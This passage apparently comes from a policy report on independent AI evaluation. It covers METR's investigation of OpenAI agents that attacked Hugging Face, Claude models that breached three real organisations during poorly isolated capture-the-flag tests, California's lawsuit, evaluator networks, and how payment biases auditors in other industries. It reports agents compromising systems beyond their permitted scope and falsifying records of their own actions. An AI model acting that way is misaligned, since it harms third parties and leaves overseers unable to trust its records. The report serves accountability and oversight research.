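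OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It had said publicly that agents used unauthorised message boards in training from May and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope. The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it. Hugging Face and the public might reasonably have considered that question more important.

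The investigators worked at OpenAI's premises and spoke in depth with nine of its researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the experimental model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated the model after the attack and that its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI and the investigators had planned a two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more during the visit. The full contents of the main message board arrived late on the last day. On 3 August, the team sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data but offered to publish without it, as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI preferred to publish sooner without the data and invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to clear up their remaining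 questions.

During the second visit, the team tested how complete its transcripts were. It randomly sampled 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those 15 to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then assembled about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and arranged a third visit for 15 and 16 August.

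The extra data gave the investigators nearly complete records, which let them follow the agents' large joint projects from start to finish. They also discovered that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They would probably have missed this if they had stopped after two days. OpenAI deserves credit for checking the gap and filling it, but the original plan was a much shorter investigation based on records that OpenAI had selected.

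Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the models they used to analyse it.

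OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes it. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen.

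In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Disclosing this was to their credit, but they didn't identify the passages that would otherwise have been harsher. This influence didn't require a threat from OpenAI, because the investigators wanted developers to keep asking for help.

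According to The Decoder, METR's general plan calls for independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, most of the transcripts, but not the main model or the training data, which would have helped them find out why the agents behaved as they did.

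The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, has stronger powers. Like a bank examiner, it can investigate without being invited, and it can subpoena evidence.

### When the test causes the incident

Evaluators can cause incidents as well as investigate them. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, three days after the last meaningful attack, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to Fortune (2026), the announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

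The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they search for hidden information by breaking into a practice system. Errors in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude came across real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, was Anthropic's partner in the evaluations.

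Anthropic has published a timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents takes place |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | It identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | It makes the incidents public |

All three incidents happened between April and July. The earliest took about three months to become public, and the later two took less time. Anthropic disclosed the earliest within a week of finding it, so most of the delay came from nobody noticing, even though the evidence was in Anthropic's transcripts and a day's search was enough to find it. The models had been running without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse. Developers often remove such safeguards to measure what a model can do, but this also makes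 accidents harder to spot.

The episode is good evidence that disclosure helps other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could have exchanged information privately, but according to Anthropic, OpenAI's public disclosure prompted the search. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, Anthropic might have kept running the same tests, and the three organisations might never have learned what had happened.

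Evaluators have reasons to keep such mistakes quiet. A testing company that admits it let a model enter strangers' systems may lose clients, and its contract may forbid it to publish without the developer's consent. The developer may not want the incident disclosed either, and the owners of those systems may not know about it. A government body has less to lose commercially. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report that Britain's AI Security Institute published about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

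Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes in this case "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That was probably the right attitude for preventing a repeat. But a contract should specify who checks that a test is isolated, who reads the transcripts and who warns the victims, because otherwise each side may assume the other is doing these jobs.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

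IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is still higher than what OpenAI had made public and what outside researchers had found. A Vietnamese newspaper gives the public total as 27 (An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*). If that is right, the state learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed.

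California says it learned little beyond the number. According to its complaint, which Smalley (2026) quotes at length in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the press that the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited its technical reports, the independent report and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with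 the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations. The state wants civil penalties, any profits from the alleged misconduct and an order to change OpenAI's practices.

OpenAI is right that other developers have had similar incidents, such as Anthropic's three, but this doesn't answer the charge that it withheld details from investigators. However, the lawsuit may make other developers more cautious about what they publish, perhaps on their lawyers' advice, because the state drew partly on what OpenAI had chosen to publish. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend more on safeguards.

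Protection modelled on the aviation system could reduce this fear for near misses and honest mistakes that a company reports promptly. It would be harder to justify for the Hugging Face attack, which harmed another company, or for misleading statements about safety, if California can prove them. In the aviation system, NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

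## How do intermediaries form networks and spread what they learn?

Evaluators learn much that would never appear in an incident report, such as how to word a task clearly for a model, or how often an AI model misgrades another model's answers. They share this knowledge through joint tests, shared software, workshops, common report formats and staff who change jobs. It is usually easy to show that a lesson reached other evaluators, but much harder to show that it changed how any of them test.

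### Joint tests and shared tools

Most of the large joint tests come from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it about a year later.

The network had published three joint tests by October 2026. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and languages. For the language part, Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, and human reviewers checked the grades. The reviewers disagreed with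 the grades more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9 per cent of the time in Japanese.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and how well they could carry out cyberattacks. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes applied lessons from the language test, such as using two AI graders and collecting more detailed notes from human reviewers. This is the clearest case of a joint test changing later practice. The AI graders still disagreed with people 15 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the grader, but the changes may have helped, because an agent's long series of actions is harder to grade than a single answer.

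It is less clear that developers learned anything. The report on the language test, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has a chapter of possible lessons for them, but there is no documented case of a developer changing a model in response.

The institutes also share software. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot send test questions to a model, handle errors and record the results. Both come with many public benchmarks, so new evaluators don't have to write every test from scratch and others can repeat their tests more easily. Singapore used Moonshot in the second and third joint tests, and the network now recommends both tools to outside evaluators. Nobody has published figures on how many have adopted them as a result.

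### From a workshop to written guidance

CAISI, the American institute, hosted the network's members and people from industry at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and consider different languages and cultures. The participants also thought templates for evaluation reports could be useful, but could not agree on how flexible the templates should be.

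In July, the network turned some of this into its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators often try several versions of a prompt to find the one that brings out a model's best performance, then report the score on the same questions. This may overestimate the model, so the network tells them to keep a separate set of questions for the final result. It also tells them to check AI graders against human judgement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) brought the guidance to an Australian audience the same month.

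The workshop may have spread existing American practice more than it produced new ideas. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft on benchmark testing. The network's guidance builds on that draft. NIST also said that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the network, so members may not always treat testing methods as a purely scientific question.

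The joint tests had less visible influence on the guidance. It does not cite any of the three test reports and has no section on languages, even though members had agreed in San Diego that languages mattered. It also leaves out tests of agents, the subject of the most recent exercise. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

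### Who controls a shared evaluation?

Taking part in a joint test does not necessarily give an institute much say over it. Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects and at what each of the network's ten members did in the three joint tests. They separated two kinds of power:

- *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test and how. An institute can hold it over the whole framework, including the harms, measures and scoring, or only over the tasks and data that it contributes to someone else's framework.
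- *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computing, data, money and access to models that an evaluation needs.

The researchers also coded evaluators' independence, which they defined as whether evaluators could choose their targets, publish, and repeat the work without anyone's approval. To find the African projects, they searched for work carried out between November 2022 and December 2025, examined 47 sources in detail and kept twelve. Three of the researchers coded every case separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

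| Who held authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design | Kenya's part in the language test and in the agent test; a Georgia Tech study of medical models; a Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | None in the language test, minimal in the agent test, not assessed in the other two |
| Africans led the design but did not control any infrastructure | Three language benchmarks (Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench); a critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Partial for the benchmarks; limited to critique and analysis for the other two |
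| Africans led the design and controlled some or all of the infrastructure | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti's analysis of tweets; Lelapa AI's language model | High for Sunbird and SAfriSenti, partial for Lelapa |

No project with design authority alone was rated more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this partly follows from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The boundaries between their categories are also debatable. They classed Lelapa's free computing credits from Microsoft as partial control of infrastructure, but AfroBench's credits from Google and OpenAI as outside control. That may be because outside partners also supplied AfroBench's infrastructure. Both projects were still rated partly independent.

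High independence didn't require much money. Sunbird used about 20 hours of processing time under a foundation grant, while SAfriSenti relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. But neither project tested a frontier developer's closed model. The team behind Uhura, which did test one, used free credits that OpenAI could withdraw.

The joint tests allow a comparison with richer countries. The table shows the number of exercises in which an institute took each role, according to the published reports.

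| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or added to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from checking and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the rules for scoring them. National income does not fully explain the pattern, because there is no record of Canada running a model either.

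Adan and colleagues suggest that this division of work can hide errors. In the agent test, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people most likely to notice their mistakes had the least control over the scoring. This is plausible, but in the earlier language test, disagreement was highest in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leads.

A larger limitation is that the study relies on public documents. A report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and the pilot report named only its three leaders. The documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models but was unable to, or was happy to specialise. Kenya's part in two of the joint tests also appears among the twelve African projects, so the second half of the study is not an independent check on the first.

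The researchers recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. This would help institutes such as Kenya's keep testing after an exercise ends. It could also make results harder to compare if each institute used different settings, so the network would need to agree on settings first.

### Evaluators organise

Private evaluators have their own association, the AI Evaluator Forum. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, is a founding member. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, gives evaluators a common format for disclosing their working conditions.

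SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows how this format can reveal limits on an evaluation. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before the release but provided only four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit the time. Readers can use the disclosure to judge how much was left untested and to compare SecureBio's testing time with another evaluator's. There is no documented case of a developer allowing more time because of the standard.

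In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed standard that would settle, for instance, when a company should tell auditors how it trained a model and whether auditors should work on company laptops. AVERI aims to make outside auditing of frontier developers effective and universal. It plans some trial audits but mostly does research, and it published its first major paper at its launch, with more than 30 co-authors besides Brundage, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

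AVERI has also produced BenchRisk, a tool for judging the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a company's internal tests and tell the public how good the tests are without revealing the questions. This could ease some disputes over redaction, although readers would still have to trust the auditor.

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. No single donor provides most of its money. Its donors include Fathom, which campaigns for government-licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could benefit if customers came to expect audits. AVERI is therefore not neutral on whether there should be more auditing, and it does not claim to be.

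AVERI's ties to developers are looser but still matter. Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered it free use of their models. These ties would become a bigger problem if AVERI's trial audits became regular work.

### Shared careers and outlook

People who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them. Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, and he hopes the institute will benefit from what he learned there. He also advises Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, according to IFP's profile *Miles Brundage*. UK AISI says in its recruitment material that it has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people probably know which records to ask for and where a company's tests are likely to be weak, but there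 is no public record of any of these moves changing a particular test.

They may also bring the industry's assumptions with them. The online essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that the closer people are to AI companies, the less obvious the case for caution seems to them. The author bases this claim on personal experience. The author also thinks developers should have to prove that their work will not kill everyone, whereas evaluators let them carry on until someone shows that a system is dangerously capable. But evaluators might privately prefer much stricter rules and test models because that is what developers allow.

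Kalkar and colleagues worry that plans for independent verification concentrate on frontier models and catastrophic risks, and neglect ordinary uses. For example, an employer might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent check. They also warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry.

One side thinks evaluators are too relaxed about catastrophe, and the other thinks they focus on it too much. Neither has measured how evaluators' backgrounds affect what they test. The best evidence that backgrounds matter comes from the joint tests, where Kenya's staff added fraud and phishing tasks based on risks in their own region.

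The usual reply is that expertise is scarce. Robin Bloomfield's point about careers crossing applies especially here, because a ban on former developer staff would exclude Brundage and some of the British institute's most senior recruits, and a ban on friendships would exclude many more. Former employees also don't always favor their old companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, is a prominent critic of the power AI companies have over evaluators. Brundage described AVERI's donors who work at AI companies as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

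This answers the charge of loyalty well, but the charge of shared assumptions less well, because a harsh critic of OpenAI may still have learned there which risks to take seriously. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, pointed out to NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too. They don't always need inside access. One of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied was a Kenyan critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. The critique used only public documents and found that the benchmark neglected tropical diseases and relied on Western assumptions about medical care.

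Mixing backgrounds therefore makes more sense than banning people with industry experience. Former developer staff are most useful for examining training records and internal systems, and people from outside the industry should have a larger say in choosing which harms to test for.

### A comparison with nuclear power

The American nuclear industry also depends on a small group of experts who know one another, because the people best able to judge a reactor's operators have often run one themselves. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that operated reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and agreed to fund it.

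About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, interviews them and compares what it finds with INPO's standards. INPO gives the company a detailed report and a rating, but does not publish either. This makes it easier for staff to be candid, but the public cannot check the results. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, and sends the lessons to every plant.

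Companies have strong reasons to act on a bad review even though it is confidential. Their chief executives learn how the other plants scored, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission serves as a backstop to INPO, with its own inspectors and the power to fine a company or shut down a reactor.

In AI, the Frontier Model Forum shares INPO's first two features, company funding and confidentiality, but its members do not inspect one another. Peer inspection would be harder in AI than it was in nuclear power, where most companies served separate regions and had few secrets from each other. Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers read its training code. Outside evaluators can partly substitute for peer inspectors because they do not compete with the companies they examine.

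Pressure from insurers has barely begun. AVERI wants insurers to take audits into account when they set prices, but frontier developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer. They also mostly lack a regulator. No American agency licenses frontier models, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for the largest developers but does not require them. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require assessments every six months. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation for now relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

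INPO's history suggests that goodwill and pressure from peers may not be enough. In the 1980s, it repeatedly criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the company replaced its top executives the following year.

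## Does payment by the assessed company change what assessors report in other industries?

INPO's inspectors work for the nuclear industry as a whole, so a plant cannot pick a more lenient team. In most industries, the company under review hires and pays its own assessor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. Researchers have studied how payment affects reports on pollution, bonds, medical products and company accounts.

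### When does an honest bad report pay?

Suppose an assessor has found a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the client may go elsewhere. If it reports that all is well, someone may later show that the report was false. A simple model compares the two costs. Honesty pays when

*q* × *L* ≥ *d* × *V*

- *q* is the chance that someone exposes a false good report.
- *L* is what the assessor loses if that happens.
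- *d* is the added chance of losing the client after a bad report.
- *V* is the value of that client's future work.

In an invented example, the chance of exposure is 5 per cent and exposure would cost the assessor $20 million, so a false report has an expected cost of 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. An unfavourable report would add 40 percentage points to the chance of losing a client worth $5 million, so honesty has an expected cost of 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. The assessor therefore does better by hiding the fault. The two costs would be equal if the chance of exposure doubled to 10 per cent, or if the client's future work were worth only $2.5 million. If the client could not drop the assessor, honesty would cost the assessor nothing.

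*V* can be the value of access instead of fees. An AI evaluator might charge a developer nothing but need access to its unreleased models for donor-funded research. If losing that access would cost the evaluator $5 million in grants, the calculation is the same.

The model leaves out conscience, which stops many people from lying even when they would profit from it. It also leaves out milder kinds of bias, such as choosing an easy test. These may be more common than lying, because bias is hard to expose when a report contains no false statements.

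### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and most factories in the trial's category hired private firms to do it. The state's pollution regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. These safeguards did not work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were often not taking all the measurements.

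The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories and made four changes there:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
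- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of those factories, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

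Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories sampled exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because a narrow pass attracted less attention than a very low reading. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system reduced this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

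The factories under the new system also polluted less. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

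Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They added the accuracy bonus a year later, and reported pollution jumped when it began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the evidence is weaker because they did not randomise the bonus separately from the other changes. They also argued that the parts depend on one another, since a central fund would achieve little if factories could still shop for an auditor, and auditors could take a higher fee without improving their work if nobody checked it.

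In the model, random assignment reduced *d* and the repeat visits raised *q*. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a combination of reforms can make auditors more honest, but it does not show that a central fund would do so alone. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers raised the money for the fund themselves. They acknowledged that the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

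### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's, one of the main American rating agencies, began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap to study the effect of who pays on ratings.

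One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot easily explain this, since it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, according to Jiang and colleagues (2011). It reduced issuers' interest costs by about a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. This is what the model predicts, because a client that pays more has a higher *V*.

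The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not that its new ratings were wrong, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) that addresses accuracy more directly. It compared how two teams inside one agency judged the same kind of complex debt security. The surveillance team, which monitored securities, was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business of issuing ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

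Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It accepts that the practice creates a potential conflict of interest but argues that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. As evidence, it reports that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while making all of them look too safe.

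Payment by investors can bias ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want such bonds but face rules that make low-rated ones expensive to hold, so a generous rating helps them. A pension fund might want an accurate rating for a bond it is considering buying but a generous one for a bond it already owns.

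An assessor's ownership can matter as well as its fees. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examines Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these shareholders had important investments. This supports the concern about AI evaluators whose investors also own shares in developers, even if the developers pay the evaluators nothing.

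### Company-sponsored medical research

Medical companies often pay for studies of their own drugs and devices. The largest body of evidence on the effects of this funding is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

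| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results showed that the product worked | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favoured the product | No clear difference (1.37) | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

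Careless methods do not seem to explain the gap. Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomized patients or followed them up. Sponsored studies did better at blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues listed several other ways a sponsor could influence a study, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). These include shaping how researchers frame the question, analyse the data and decide which results to report. For example, a company could compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival treatment. An auditor who checked every number in the resulting paper might find them all correct.

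These studies are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat trial because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favorable results without any bias. This could explain part of the gap in results, but it is a poor explanation for conclusions that claim more than the results support.

Sharing the funding might reduce bias towards the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those funded by industry and others. But trials that attract public money may also differ in kind from those that companies fund alone.

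The evidence from animal research is mixed. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal tests of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without company money. Even so, 18 of 19 company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others, though a gap this size could be due to chance. Company-sponsored studies may have found smaller benefits because companies need accurate results when deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials. An AI developer may similarly want to know about a model's faults but not want its customers to know.

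### Accountants and their fees

The collapse of the energy company Enron is the usual warning about auditors' fees. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from Enron for consulting, so *V* for Andersen had to include the consulting work as well as the audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

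Andersen did not survive the scandal, so *L* could hardly have been larger. The threat may not have deterred the firm because its partners thought exposure was unlikely. The people who worked on the Enron account may also have had more to gain from keeping it than they expected to lose if the firm got into trouble. The model treats an assessor as one decision-maker, but in a large firm the gains and losses from a false report can fall on different people.

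Koivula and Tlaie also say that research on financial auditing shows that auditors' findings are systematically biased in management's favour. They give no figures, and a single scandal cannot show how often fees change an auditor's opinion, so the evidence from accounting is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) and a later article by Bazerman and other colleagues give a psychological explanation. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. If so, penalties for lying may not help much, because the auditors would believe what they write.

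The Gujarat trial suggests that this bias is not always so hard to correct, because the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. But those auditors were measuring chemicals in water and smoke, which leaves less room for self-deception than estimating what a company's assets are worth or judging whether an AI safeguard is good enough.

After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services an auditor can sell to the same client. These changes should have raised *q* and *L* and reduced *V*. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it. Companies still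 choose and pay their auditors, so a client can still punish an auditor for an unwelcome opinion.

### Why the Health Effects Institute could publish unwelcome findings

Company-funded assessments do not always reach the conclusion that companies want. In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults and found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of about 552,000 adults found a 17 per cent difference. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used both studies to support new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress challenged the findings and wanted outsiders to examine the data.

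Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise a new analysis. The EPA and 28 vehicle and engine companies jointly funded the institute at the time. The companies had reason to hope the analysis would find a weaker link, because engines produce fine particles.

In the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the researchers checked a sample of the original data and repeated the original calculations. They got increases of 28 and 18 per cent, very close to the published figures. They then tried many other statistical methods and explanations. The link with fine particles remained, though it weakened when they allowed for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities. It was stronger among people who had not finished high school. The institute's extended analysis of the Cancer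 Society's data, published in 2009, again confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be higher than previously thought, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

Several of the institute's rules may have made this possible:

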